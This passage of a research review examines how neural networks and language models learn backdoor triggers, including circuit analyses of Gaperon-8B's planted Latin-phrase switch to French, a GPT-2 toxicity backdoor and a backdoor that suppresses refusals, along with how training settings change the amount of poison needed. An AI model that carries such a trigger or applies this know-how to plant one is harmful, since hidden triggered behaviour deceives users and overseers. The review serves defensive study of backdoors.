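Zhang and colleagues kept the network and trigger the same but changed the rule for which images the trigger should affect. When a patch had to make the network classify images of every class as the target class, the angle was about 79°. When the patch had to work on only one class and leave the others unaffected, the angle dropped to about 50°. The network has to recognize the victim class to follow this second rule, so the backdoor shares features with the ordinary task. In one such case, Fine-Pruning reduced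 the attack's success rate from 91.57% to 50.12%. How separate a backdoor is therefore depends partly on its rule, and a network can learn one that is not very separate. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites two attacks by Qi and colleagues as counterexamples to the claim that poisoned and clean images always form distinct clusters inside the network.

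Less separate backdoors were not obviously slower to learn either. After 10 epochs, the Composite attack succeeded 93% of the time, the same as the Instagram attack. But each attack followed its own original procedure, and the experiment did not measure the minimum number of poisoned examples each one needed.

The dissected networks had also trained on many poisoned examples. In Fine-Pruning, the traffic-sign data contained a poisoned copy of every training image, and 300 of the 3,300 speech samples were poisoned. Zhang and colleagues found similar angles at poisoning rates from 1% to 50%, but even 1% of CIFAR-10 is about 500 images. A backdoor learned from only 50 images might use different neurons.

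If spare capacity makes backdoors easy to learn, narrower networks should need more poisoned examples to learn the trigger, even while their clean accuracy is still high. A direct test would be to train networks of several widths on the same clean data and count the poisoned examples each one needs. Existing results are mixed. Wu and Wang planted a BadNets backdoor in MobileNet-V2, which they describe as a low-capacity model. But when Zhu and colleagues tested three vision transformers at a 1% poisoning rate, only the largest learned the trigger. Larger transformers may also learn rare features faster in general, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of unused capacity.

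## A Latin phrase in an 8-billion-parameter language model

Pruning experiments reveal little about how a trigger leads to the output. Researchers have traced this process in the most detail in Gaperon-8B, a language model that switches from English to French after the Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat".

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained three English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They deliberately planted a harmless backdoor so that others could study it. The pretraining text included 25,600 passages that switched from English to French after a Latin phrase, and another 25,600 that switched to German after a different phrase. Each passage appeared once. When the phrases were tested on 1,000 new documents, the 8-billion-parameter model switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3%. The poisoned passages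 came from the UK AI Security Institute through a collaboration with Souly, whose team had planted a similar switch in Pythia.

### Following a signal through a transformer

Gaperon-8B is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It processes text as a row of positions, one for each token, and keeps a list of 4,096 numbers at each position, called the residual stream. Each of its 32 layers adds to these numbers in two steps. First, 32 attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Then an MLP, a small feedforward network, processes each position separately. For the residual stream $r_i$ at position $i$, leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

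$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + \text{attention}(r_1, \dots, r_i), \qquad r_i \leftarrow r_i + \text{MLP}(r_i)$$

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. These logits determine the next token. To switch to French, the model therefore has to change the residual stream at the last position, and only attention heads can bring information there from earlier parts of the trigger.

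Researchers use two main tools to find such information. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the residual stream of one layer, for example to tell French text from English. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it by copying an activation from one run into another and measuring how the output changes.

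Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, applied both tools to the French trigger in Gaperon-8B. They ran the model on an English text followed by the trigger, then ran it again with random noise in place of the trigger tokens. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the triggered run. They measured the output by the logit difference $D$, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, and calculated how much of the trigger's effect the restored activation brought back:

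$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

The median difference was about 5.5 with the trigger and $-0.9$ with noise. An activation that raised it from $-0.9$ to 2.3 would have a recovery of 50%.

### Assembling the phrase

Each prompt ended with the nine-token trigger. Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at the trigger's last token, one layer at a time, and recovery rose mostly between layers 3 and 7 (of layers 0 to 31). When they restored all nine trigger positions instead, recovery was about 100% from the first layer. The early layers therefore gather information spread across the nine positions into the last one.

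This computation is spread across many attention heads. None of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 had a recovery above about 3%, and the ten strongest together accounted for only 20% to 25%. The rest presumably comes from weaker heads, from heads acting in combination and from the MLPs. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens at random, every head's effect was close to zero.

Rearranging the three whole words did much less damage. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, between 96.2% and 96.6% in four other orders, and 69.8% when completely reversed. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that heads first combine the tokens of each word and then add the three words together at the last position. Addition alone would make all six orders equally effective, so the model must use some information about order. The reversal is the only arrangement in which no two words keep their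 original relative order, so the detector may need at least one pair in the right order.

The model learned a looser rule than the training data required. Some fine-tuned backdoors follow even looser rules. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that poisoned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also responded to different trigger words, and that the trigger worked about equally well anywhere in the prompt.

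The choice of replacement for the trigger affects how precisely one can locate the assembly. Random noise sometimes made the model write repeated characters or fragments of code, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated their main tests with common English words instead. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods gave recovery rates within about three percentage points of each other. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words. The trigger was absent from the earlier positions in both cases, so the 47% must come from information that had already reached the last position by then. Part of the assembly therefore probably happens before layer 3, although the researchers think this does not affect their account of the stages.

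### The middle layers

Kulumba and colleagues' most striking claim is that the trigger's signal travels from the early layers to the last one in a part of the residual stream that is orthogonal to the model's natural direction for French. They base this on probes trained at each layer on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes detected ordinary French at every layer. For triggered prompts, they gave French a probability near zero through much of the middle and later network, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and close to 1 at the last layer.

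Kulumba and colleagues' measurements make "orthogonal" hard to justify. They estimated the natural French direction by subtracting the activations for each of 30 English sentences from those for its French counterpart and averaging the differences. The differences pointed in similar directions only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal seemed most hidden, there was no stable French direction for it to be orthogonal to. The researchers concede this and rely mainly on the causal tests.

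A simpler interpretation is also possible: the probes may track the language of the text so far, rather than the language the model is about to write. They learned to distinguish French sentences from English ones, and a triggered prompt is an English text with a Latin phrase at the end. A probe that tracks the text so far would correctly classify it as English, even if the model was about to write French. English prompts that ask for a French translation would separate these two possibilities. With only 60 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, many different probes would also fit the data perfectly, and some of them might respond to the trigger.

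The causal tests are more convincing, though part of their result follows from the design. Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the last position of a triggered prompt at one layer at a time. At every layer, noise eliminated the preference for French and ordinary words reduced it by about 95%. This is almost inevitable in the late layers, because the model computes the next token from that position. In the early layers, the corruption also removes the last piece of the trigger. A more informative result is that corrupting all eight other trigger positions had almost no effect from layer 28 onwards. Together with the restoration tests, this shows that the last position carries the signal through layers where the probes found no sign of French, but not which direction the signal takes there.

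The middle layers may do more than pass the signal along. Restoring the output of the attention heads in layer 17 recovered 22% of the effect on average, with large variation between prompts. When the researchers prevented the later layers from attending to the trigger tokens, the signal survived, but it weakened as they extended this restriction back to layer 17. Some information about the trigger therefore seems to reach the last position long after layer 7. Further tests did not establish what layer 17 does.

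In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) later found directions in the middle layers that control the switch. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests, which helps to exclude general features for French. In Gaperon-8B, adding one such feature at layer 15 made the model continue untriggered prompts in French up to 95% of the time. Removing the selected features on triggered prompts lowered the rate of French by 38 percentage points.

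These are the best results from many runs, and a different type of autoencoder gave almost no control at the same layer. Many features that detected the trigger nearly perfectly had little effect when the researchers removed or added them, especially features in the outputs of attention heads and MLPs. A component can therefore respond reliably to the trigger without helping cause the switch.

### French from the last layer

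The MLP in the last layer had the largest effect of any single component. Restoring its output alone recovered about 62% of the trigger's effect, which suggests that this MLP turns the signal into higher logits for French tokens. The 62% and the 22% from layer 17 come from separate interventions, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

Kulumba and colleagues argue that this MLP processes the trigger's signal in the same way as ordinary French. That is plausible, since the probes detect both at the last layer. However, the patching tests cover only prompts with the trigger or its scrambled tokens. The researchers compared activations on ordinary French prompts but didn't use those prompts to test which components produce French. Evidence that the backdoor reuses parts of the model's normal language processing comes mainly from an earlier paper.

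### Heads shared with ordinary language

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that matter both for the trigger and for ordinary changes of language. To find the trigger heads, they compared prompts containing the real phrase with prompts containing fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens. To find the language heads, they compared French, German, Italian or Spanish contexts with English ones. In both cases, they measured how much restoring a head's average output raised the probability of the correct first token in the target language.

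They took the ten most influential heads from each comparison and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. If the two sets share $x$ heads, then

$$J = \frac{x}{20-x}$$

Across the three models and two triggers, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning the sets shared three to six of their ten heads. In Gaperon-8B, they shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten from its 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

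The overlap is much larger than chance, but chance is a weak baseline. Both tests measure the probability of a token in the target language, so heads that strongly influence the output in general could appear in both sets. Comparing these sets with heads that matter for an unrelated change in output would show how specific the overlap is to language.

Lasnier and colleagues also took the most influential shared head in each model and calculated the cosine similarity between its average output after the trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. A value of 1 means the two outputs point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The values ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. For French in Gaperon-8B, the similarity was 0.37, so the two outputs were related but far from identical.

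Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder for all three models to predict, with and without the trigger. It had almost no effect on French in the two larger models, so the shared heads are not necessary for the French switch in Gaperon-8B, the same backdoor that Kulumba and colleagues analyzed. Lasnier and colleagues think that extensive French training gave the two larger models several ways to produce French.

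The heads that assemble the trigger are in the early layers, while three of the shared heads for French in Gaperon-8B are in layers 27 and 30. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the trigger representation forms within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers across the three models. Together, the two papers' results suggest that early layers detect the phrase and a later stage partly reuses the model's language processing.

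This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the same five researchers wrote all three papers on Gaperon's circuits, and three of them had helped create the models.

### Circuits for other behaviours

In an early study, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) located a different backdoor in a different kind of component, the early MLPs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers) to write toxic text after a three-word phrase. Attack success, measured as the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier gave to the output, was only 0.29 for triggered prompts. Replacing the output of the second, third, fourth or sixth MLP with its average lowered this to between 0.13 and 0.19. Attention heads beyond the first layer mattered less, and components after the eighth layer had little effect.

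Training could also put the backdoor elsewhere. When Lamparth and Reuel froze a single MLP during fine-tuning, attack success fell to between 0.12 and 0.14, whether they froze the second MLP or the 22nd. They warn that their results may not extend to larger models or stronger attacks.

Later studies of other behaviours also tend to find important early components. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer when a trigger phrase came first. In a 32-layer model, no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) studied a backdoor, planted through training on human feedback, that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests when the trigger was present. Making a single attention head attend equally to all tokens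 reduced attack success most when the head was in layer 5 or 11.

The pattern has exceptions. According to Lasnier and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer found in 2025 that poisoning changed attention mainly in the later layers of Qwen2.5-3B. Baker and Babu-Saheer compared a poisoned model with a clean one, so some of the differences may come from the extra training rather than the trigger.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a small set of attention heads that concentrated on the trigger tokens in poisoned BERT sentiment classifiers. This rarely happened in clean models, which suggests that training gave these heads a new role in detecting the trigger.

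*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the idea that backdoors reuse existing mechanisms. The researchers searched fine-tuned models for a small set of components responsible for a backdoor. Removing one such set, 0.42% of the model, reduced attack success from 100% to 0.4% and preserved more than 99% of general performance. They conclude that safety-related behaviours such as backdoors depend on components separate from those for general abilities.

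The search was biased toward this conclusion because it penalized overlap between the backdoor's components and those kept for normal use. Removing a detector would also disable a backdoor even if the model produced the output with its ordinary components. The result therefore shows that some essential part of the backdoor is separable, but the rest may still reuse ordinary components.

### A new detector and an existing routine

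These studies suggest why backdoors are easy to learn. A model that can already write French only has to recognize the phrase and connect it to processing it already has. It doesn't have to learn French vocabulary or grammar from the poisoned texts.

The mathematics of training shows how existing abilities could help. Let $w_k$ be the vector that converts the final residual stream $r$ into the logit of token $k$, and $p_k$ the probability that the model gives to that token. If the correct next token is $y$, gradient descent pushes the residual stream in the direction

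$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r} = w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

After the trigger, $y$ is a French word, while the model gives most of the probability to English ones. Each poisoned text therefore pushes the output away from likely English tokens and toward a French one, though the French word varies. If the model's vectors for French tokens share a component, the push along that component adds up across the poisoned texts, while the parts specific to individual words vary. The error signal reaches earlier layers through the layers above them, so any mechanism the model already has for producing French can guide how the detector forms. A model that had never trained on French would have to learn that mechanism too.

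Lamparth and Reuel tested something close to this in three-layer toy models. The models first learned that positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. The researchers then added a backdoor that made the models switch from positive to negative words. The backdoors were strongest when this second stage trained only the word embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and the first MLP. The rest of the model could already continue with negative words, so changing the first stages was enough. This result supports the explanation more directly than an analysis of a finished model does, but the toy models had only 338,000 parameters and an artificial vocabulary.

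A model that already has a routine for producing the output still needs training examples to learn the trigger. Antoun and colleagues also tested Apertus, a family of multilingual models whose training data contained 50 poisoned conversations, each used twice, meant to make the models answer in German. The trigger did not work reliably, and they suspect there were too few examples.

The German trigger in Gaperon worked 98.3% of the time, although German made up less than 1% of the training text. Kulumba and colleagues could not trace its circuit reliably, and Antoun and colleagues could steer the 8-billion-parameter model into German at layer 15 no more than 7% of the time in their main setting. Given how well the trigger worked, these difficulties don't show that weak language skills make a backdoor harder to plant. The model also saw a lot of German, since even half a per cent of 2 trillion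 tokens is 10 billion.

The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues suggests that a backdoor can teach a model to produce something it hasn't already learned to produce. Ordinary training gives a model little reason to write random tokens, but 250 poisoned documents were enough to make it do so, perhaps because gibberish is a crude output. A better test of the reuse explanation would keep the trigger and model the same and vary the output language, from one the model writes well to one it hardly knows. If reuse matters, the model should need more poisoned examples for the unfamiliar language.

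### From French to harmful behaviour

The trigger needs to act only briefly to switch the language, because once the model has written a few French words, they help keep it writing in French. The patching experiments measured only the first token after the prompt. A backdoor that makes an agent carry out a series of actions might need the trigger's signal for much longer, or need to store it somewhere other than the last position.

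The model's training also did nothing to discourage French. Developers do train assistants to refuse harmful requests, so a harmful backdoor may have to suppress a refusal as well as activate an ability. Antoun and colleagues expect that such backdoors could connect to abilities that safety training normally holds back. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits or require dedicated ones.

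Gaperon also learned its trigger from about a hundred times as many poisoned texts as the models in the 250-document experiment, so it may have developed a more elaborate detector than a model that barely learned the backdoor. The three circuit papers examine finished models, so they don't show whether the detector formed gradually or suddenly, or whether it connected to the French output from the start. Repeating the patching tests on intermediate checkpoints, which Godey and colleagues planned to publish, could answer both questions.

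## Learning curves under different training settings

We can also test why a model learns a trigger by keeping the poisoned examples the same and changing the training settings. A new setting can weaken a backdoor by leaving the model less capacity for an extra rule, by making the trigger less available or less reliable, or by reducing how much the poisoned examples change the parameters, much as taking fewer gradient steps would.

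### Raising the weight of the poison from zero

In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, which first appeared in 2021, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues gave the poisoned examples an adjustable weight $\beta$. For each value of $\beta$, training looks for the parameters

$$w^*(\beta) = \arg\min_w\left[L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \beta L_{\text{poisoned}}(w) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2\right]$$

At $\beta = 0$, the classifier ignores the poison, and at $\beta = 1$ the poison counts in full. The last term is regularization, here a penalty on large parameters, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test images, measured against the attacker's labels, falls as $\beta$ rises. Its horizontal axis is therefore the weight of the poison, not training time as in the loss curves of Li and colleagues. The researchers summarize the curve by its slope at the start, rescaled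 to lie between $-1$ and 1:

$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{dL}{d\beta}\right)_{\beta=0}$$

A value near 0 means that a little poison changes nothing, and a value near 1 means that the loss drops steeply.

Most of the experiments used simple classifiers, such as logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs). Each classifier was trained on 1,500 images from two classes, such as the digits 7 and 1 or aeroplanes and frogs, with 1%, 10% or 20% poison. The curve fell faster with weaker regularization, more poison, or a larger or more visible trigger. In a toy example, an SVM with a regularization penalty of $\lambda = 10$ reached a low loss on triggered points only at $\beta = 1$, while one with $\lambda = 1$ did so at a low $\beta$.

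Some settings produced classifiers that were accurate on clean images and mostly ignored the trigger. Fewer settings did so when the researchers doubled the patch's side length, from 3 to 6 pixels on the digits and from 8 to 16 on the photographs. They recommend regularizing as strongly as possible and accepting a small loss of clean accuracy. According to one sentence in the paper, the safe settings for linear classifiers are those with weak regularization, but this contradicts the paper's curves and its recommendation.

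### Why a penalty affects the trigger most

The mathematics behind the slope suggests why regularization can slow the trigger more than the ordinary task. For a small $\beta$, the best parameters move at the rate

$$\frac{dw^*}{d\beta} = -H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{poisoned}}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the clean loss and the penalty. Suppose that the clean loss has curvature $h$ along one direction and the poisoned examples push in that direction with gradient $g$. If this direction is independent of the others, the parameter moves at a rate of $g/(h+2\lambda)$.

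Clean images hardly vary along a typical trigger direction, so $h$ is small there and the penalty dominates. If $h$ is 0.01 for the trigger and 10 for a useful feature, raising $\lambda$ from 0.005 to 0.5 makes the response to the poison about 50 times weaker. The weight on the useful feature, which is proportional to $h/(h+2\lambda)$ for squared loss, shrinks by only about 9%. A much stronger penalty would damage useful features too, starting with those that are rare in the clean data, because their $h$ is small.

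The formula also shows why a larger trigger shrinks the range of safe settings. A stronger trigger increases both the gradient in training and the effect on a test image, so the drop in loss grows with the square of the trigger's strength. Doubling a patch's side length quadruples its area and roughly quadruples the squared strength, enough to offset a penalty about four times as strong.

These results support the capacity explanation, if capacity means how large the weights can become. In the linear classifiers, the weights grew as the poison gained influence. Flexible SVMs with a nonlinear kernel could learn the backdoor without such growth. Broadening the kernel, so that each training example influenced more distant inputs, flattened the backdoor curves. Hayase and Oh, in contrast, thought that influence between distant examples made their neural tangent kernel more vulnerable, so a kernel's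 reach alone does not predict vulnerability.

### Neural networks react to very little poison

Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained networks on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. The networks had to label each image containing the trigger as the class after its true class in a list, so they still had to recognize the object.

| Network | Epochs | Attack success, 5% poison | Attack success, 15% poison | Clean accuracy, 5% poison |
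|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.63% | 88.04% | 95.88% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.56% | 88.93% | 97.37% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 71.97% | 94.40% | 97.81% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.67% | 95.09% | 98.81% |

At 5% poison, the larger network and longer training both helped the attack, and network size mattered more. At 15%, the differences were small. A smaller network or shorter training therefore raised the amount of poison needed but did not prevent the backdoor. The larger network, ResNet-50, is also a better classifier, so its higher attack success could come from better features rather than spare capacity.

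The slope does little to distinguish these networks. Measured over the smallest change in $\beta$, from 0 to 0.01, it was between 0.9955 and 0.9992 in all eight cases, although attack success ranged from 42% to 95%. Undoing the arctangent shows the change in loss more clearly. In the ResNet-50 trained for 50 epochs with 5% poison, the loss on triggered images fell by about 8 when $\beta$ rose from 0 to 0.01, a hundredth of the normal weight, and by about 10 in total once $\beta$ reached 1.

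In the ResNet-18 trained for 10 epochs, the two drops were 1.4 and 6.5. But a network that classifies clean images very confidently gives the attacker's label almost no probability, so its loss starts higher and can fall further. A steep slope can therefore reflect confidence on clean images as well as vulnerability to the trigger.

### Cropping and mixing images

Most of the direct evidence on data augmentation is several years old. It covers Cutout, the blanking-out method that weakened the one-pixel shortcut, and two methods that mix images. Mixup blends two images and their labels, so a mixture of 25% dog and 75% ship is labeled 25% dog and 75% ship. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and weights their labels by area.

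In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues found that CutMix greatly weakened a backdoor and raised validation accuracy by 9%. In *DP-InstaHide* (2021), CutMix reduced attack success from 98.3% to 14.1% in the most aggressive setting. Mixup helped only when some images in the target class lacked the patch.

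The difference may come from how the methods treat labels. Suppose CutMix pastes a quarter of a poisoned "dog" image onto a ship. If that quarter includes the whole patch, the trigger is fully visible but the label is only 25% "dog". If it misses the patch, the label is still 25% "dog" with no trigger. Both cases make the trigger a less reliable sign of the attacker's label. Mixup would reduce both the patch's strength and the "dog" share of the label to a quarter, which keeps them in proportion.

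This supports the explanation based on availability and reliability, and it implies that the effect should depend on the trigger. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) reports such a dependence, although it tested the removal of backdoors that networks had already learned. Cutout lowered the BadNets patch's success rate from 100% to 28.17%, but lowered the Trojan watermark's only to 50.22%. Mixup lowered the two rates to 68.22% and 96.20%, respectively. Clean accuracy fell in all four cases, by as much as 9 percentage points.

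*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) extends the finding to models trained on unlabelled images. In these models, a variant of CutMix kept attack success low at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%. Milder augmentation may only delay a backdoor, as it seemed to do in some *BackdoorBench* runs.

### Smaller steps

A lower learning rate makes every update smaller, including those from poisoned examples. Zhu, Qin and colleagues, in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), varied the learning rate and the number of epochs while fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews. They expected more epochs at a lower rate to be roughly equivalent to fewer epochs at a higher one. Their results for a trigger sentence make it possible to check this:

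| Epochs | Learning rate | Epochs × learning rate | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 99.89% | 94.89% |
| 2 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 86.95% | 93.03% |
| 10 | $1\times10^{-6}$ | $1\times10^{-5}$ | 94.08% | 93.03% |
| 1 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 35.20% | 90.77% |
| 10 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 60.75% | 91.60% |

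Clean accuracy depends almost entirely on the product. Attack success also depends on it, but was higher with ten small passes than with one or two larger ones. This is good evidence for the gradient-step explanation, and it fits Souly and colleagues' suggestion that the number of updates on poison matters as well as the amount. The paper gives only one figure for each setting, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

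Cutting attack success from 99.89% to 60.75% lowered clean accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points. The backdoor can still form if the attacker adds more poisoned data, as Souly and colleagues found when they lowered the learning rate of GPT-3.5-turbo.

After the attack, a low learning rate helps the backdoor survive because it shrinks the updates from clean data. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that the success rates of two older backdoors in BERT fell below 50% when later clean fine-tuning used a learning rate of $7\times10^{-5}$, slightly above the usual range. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) reports the same effect but cautions that large learning rates can reduce clean accuracy.

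Batch size should matter for a similar reason. At a fixed learning rate, doubling the batch size halves each poisoned example's share of an update. But engineers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, which cancels the effect. There is little direct evidence on how batch size affects trigger learning.

In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) varied batch size, learning rate and seven other settings together on CIFAR-10, using a deliberately easy trigger that covered 5% of the input. With the original settings, three poisoned images among 50,000 were enough to bring attack success halfway to its maximum. They then searched for settings that balanced accuracy on clean data against resistance to the backdoor. Across several image and text tasks, the settings they found raised the amount of poisoned data needed three- to fivefold, with a slight loss of accuracy.

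No single setting accounted for much of this resistance. Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, had the highest importance score for the backdoor, at 0.07, while batch size and learning rate each scored 0.05. For clean accuracy, the choice of optimizer scored 0.36. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that different settings matter for the two tasks. Even so, five times three images is only 15, so an attacker with slightly more poisoned images could still succeed with a trigger this large.

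### Stopping early

Ending training early can prevent a backdoor only if the model learns the ordinary task first. Zhu, Qin and colleagues found that RoBERTa's clean accuracy rose before attack success. They suggest that pretraining had already given the model features for the ordinary task. Those features would then have a head start over the trigger in the race Li and Liu describe.

At a low learning rate, a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet learned most of the CIFAR-10 task before it learned the patch trigger. Li and colleagues had found the reverse order in networks without pretraining. Stopping training after five epochs sharply reduced attack success but also somewhat lowered accuracy on clean images. Early stopping did not work against the Blend trigger, which covers the whole image. Whether the network learns the task or the trigger first therefore depends on the type of trigger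 as well as on pretraining.

Results for text also vary. Stopping after one epoch instead of 15 cut the trigger sentence's success rate from 100% to 35.20%, but the rate for an attack that rewrote reviews in a biblical style fell only from 87.28% to 61.84%. An attack based on sentence structure hardly weakened on a set of news articles. Wu, Zhang and colleagues had found that BERT reduced its error faster on poisoned reviews than on clean ones, but they measured error on part of the model's output rather than attack success on new text, so their result is not directly comparable with these success rates.

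Early stopping supports the gradient-step explanation, but it only interrupts learning that would otherwise continue. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), the behaviour of models with 3 and 11 billion parameters changed most after three to six epochs. A developer who trained for longer to improve performance on the ordinary task would also give the model more time to learn the trigger.

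*BadLingual* (2025) reports an exception in which more training made a backdoor less useful to the attacker. The trigger was the language of the prompt, and the attacker wanted it to work across many tasks. After too many training steps, it worked less well on new tasks, perhaps because the model had begun to rely on details of the poisoned examples. The decline may have begun before 500 steps for French, but only after 2,000 for German and Italian.

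### A bottleneck that may not limit capacity

Zhu, Qin and colleagues also tried to reduce the model's capacity. They froze RoBERTa and trained only small added modules, whose parameters they generated through a bottleneck. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 cut the success rate of trigger words from 97.15% to 8.11%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%. This looks like strong evidence that a backdoor needs spare capacity.

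But the published equations allow another interpretation. Leaving out a constant term, they give

$$V = PI$$

where $I$ is the list of $k$ numbers and $P$ is a matrix that training can also change. The list is the same for every input. Even with $k = 1$, a suitable $P$ can therefore produce any set of parameters $V$, so the narrow bottleneck does not rule out any model that the wide one allows.

What changes is the speed. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to $V$, an ordinary gradient step on $P$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by

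$$\Delta V = -\eta\,\lVert I\rVert^2 g$$

If the entries of $I$ have similar sizes, cutting their number from 32 to 4 makes the step about eight times smaller. Optimizers that rescale gradients change the exact factor, but a narrower bottleneck still makes the steps smaller. So the experiment may belong with those on the learning rate, and a fair test of capacity would adjust the learning rate to keep the step size constant.

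Poisoning more of the training data partly overcame the restriction. With a bottleneck of one number, raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 20% increased the success rate of the sentence-structure attack from 42.11% to 65.90%. The trigger-word attack remained weak, with its success rate rising only from 10.20% to 14.47% as the poisoning rate increased from 2.5% to 12.5%.

### Clipped and noisy gradients

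Differentially private training (DP-SGD) limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example. It shortens each example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$, which is called clipping, and adds random noise to the sum:

$$\text{update} = -\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

Clipping removes the advantage that mislabelled examples get from their large gradients. If a poisoned example has a gradient of length 10 and a clean one has a gradient of length 1, clipping at a threshold of $C = 1$ reduces the poisoned example's influence by nine tenths and leaves the clean one's unchanged. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) notes that many poisoning attacks work much worse with clipping, even without noise. An attacker can respond by making the poisoned gradients distinctive in direction as well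 as large.

Noise then hides what remains of the poisoned signal, unless there is enough poison. In *HaS-Nets* (2020), one noise setting stopped an attack at a poisoning rate of 1%, but an attack at 3% succeeded 85.9% of the time. Both steps support the gradient-step explanation because they reduce how far each poisoned example moves the parameters in a direction useful to the attack. They too raise the amount of poison needed but don't rule out a backdoor.

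*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) studied a model that many participants train together, some of them under the attacker's control. Clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

*Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) found that DP-SGD weakened backdoors on CIFAR-10, but the size of the effect depended on the noise, the clipping limit, the optimizer and the learning rate. The paper suggests that a network trained with heavy noise, strong clipping and a low learning rate may barely learn the ordinary images yet still retain the trigger. This is plausible because poisoned gradients can be more consistent than clean ones, as they were in the *BackdoorBench* measurements, so noise obscures them less easily.

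### Larger models learn faster, with exceptions

If spare capacity helps a model learn a backdoor, larger models should be more vulnerable. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* describes an early test on models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, each trained on 100 poisoned examples. The poison caused more than twice as many errors in the 3-billion-parameter model as in the smallest, and larger models needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate.

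*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that, across several model families, larger models learned harmful or undesirable behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data faster on average. The effect was statistically significant on two datasets after five epochs. In the Gemma-2 family, however, larger models were probably less susceptible. The study covers a broader range of behaviour than trigger-activated backdoors, so its results may not apply exactly to backdoors.

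Newer experiments also differ on whether model size matters. Hu and colleagues found in 2026 that it had a strong effect, whereas Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor at every size they tested. The two results are compatible if size mainly affects how fast a model learns from each poisoned example. Size would then matter most when the behaviour is difficult or there are few poisoned examples, and hardly at all when there are well over the threshold number.

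As with the vision transformers, faster learning is weak evidence for spare capacity. A fairer comparison would be to train models of different sizes to the same clean accuracy, then count the poisoned updates each needs to learn the trigger. If larger models still needed fewer updates, better performance on the ordinary task alone would not explain their advantage.
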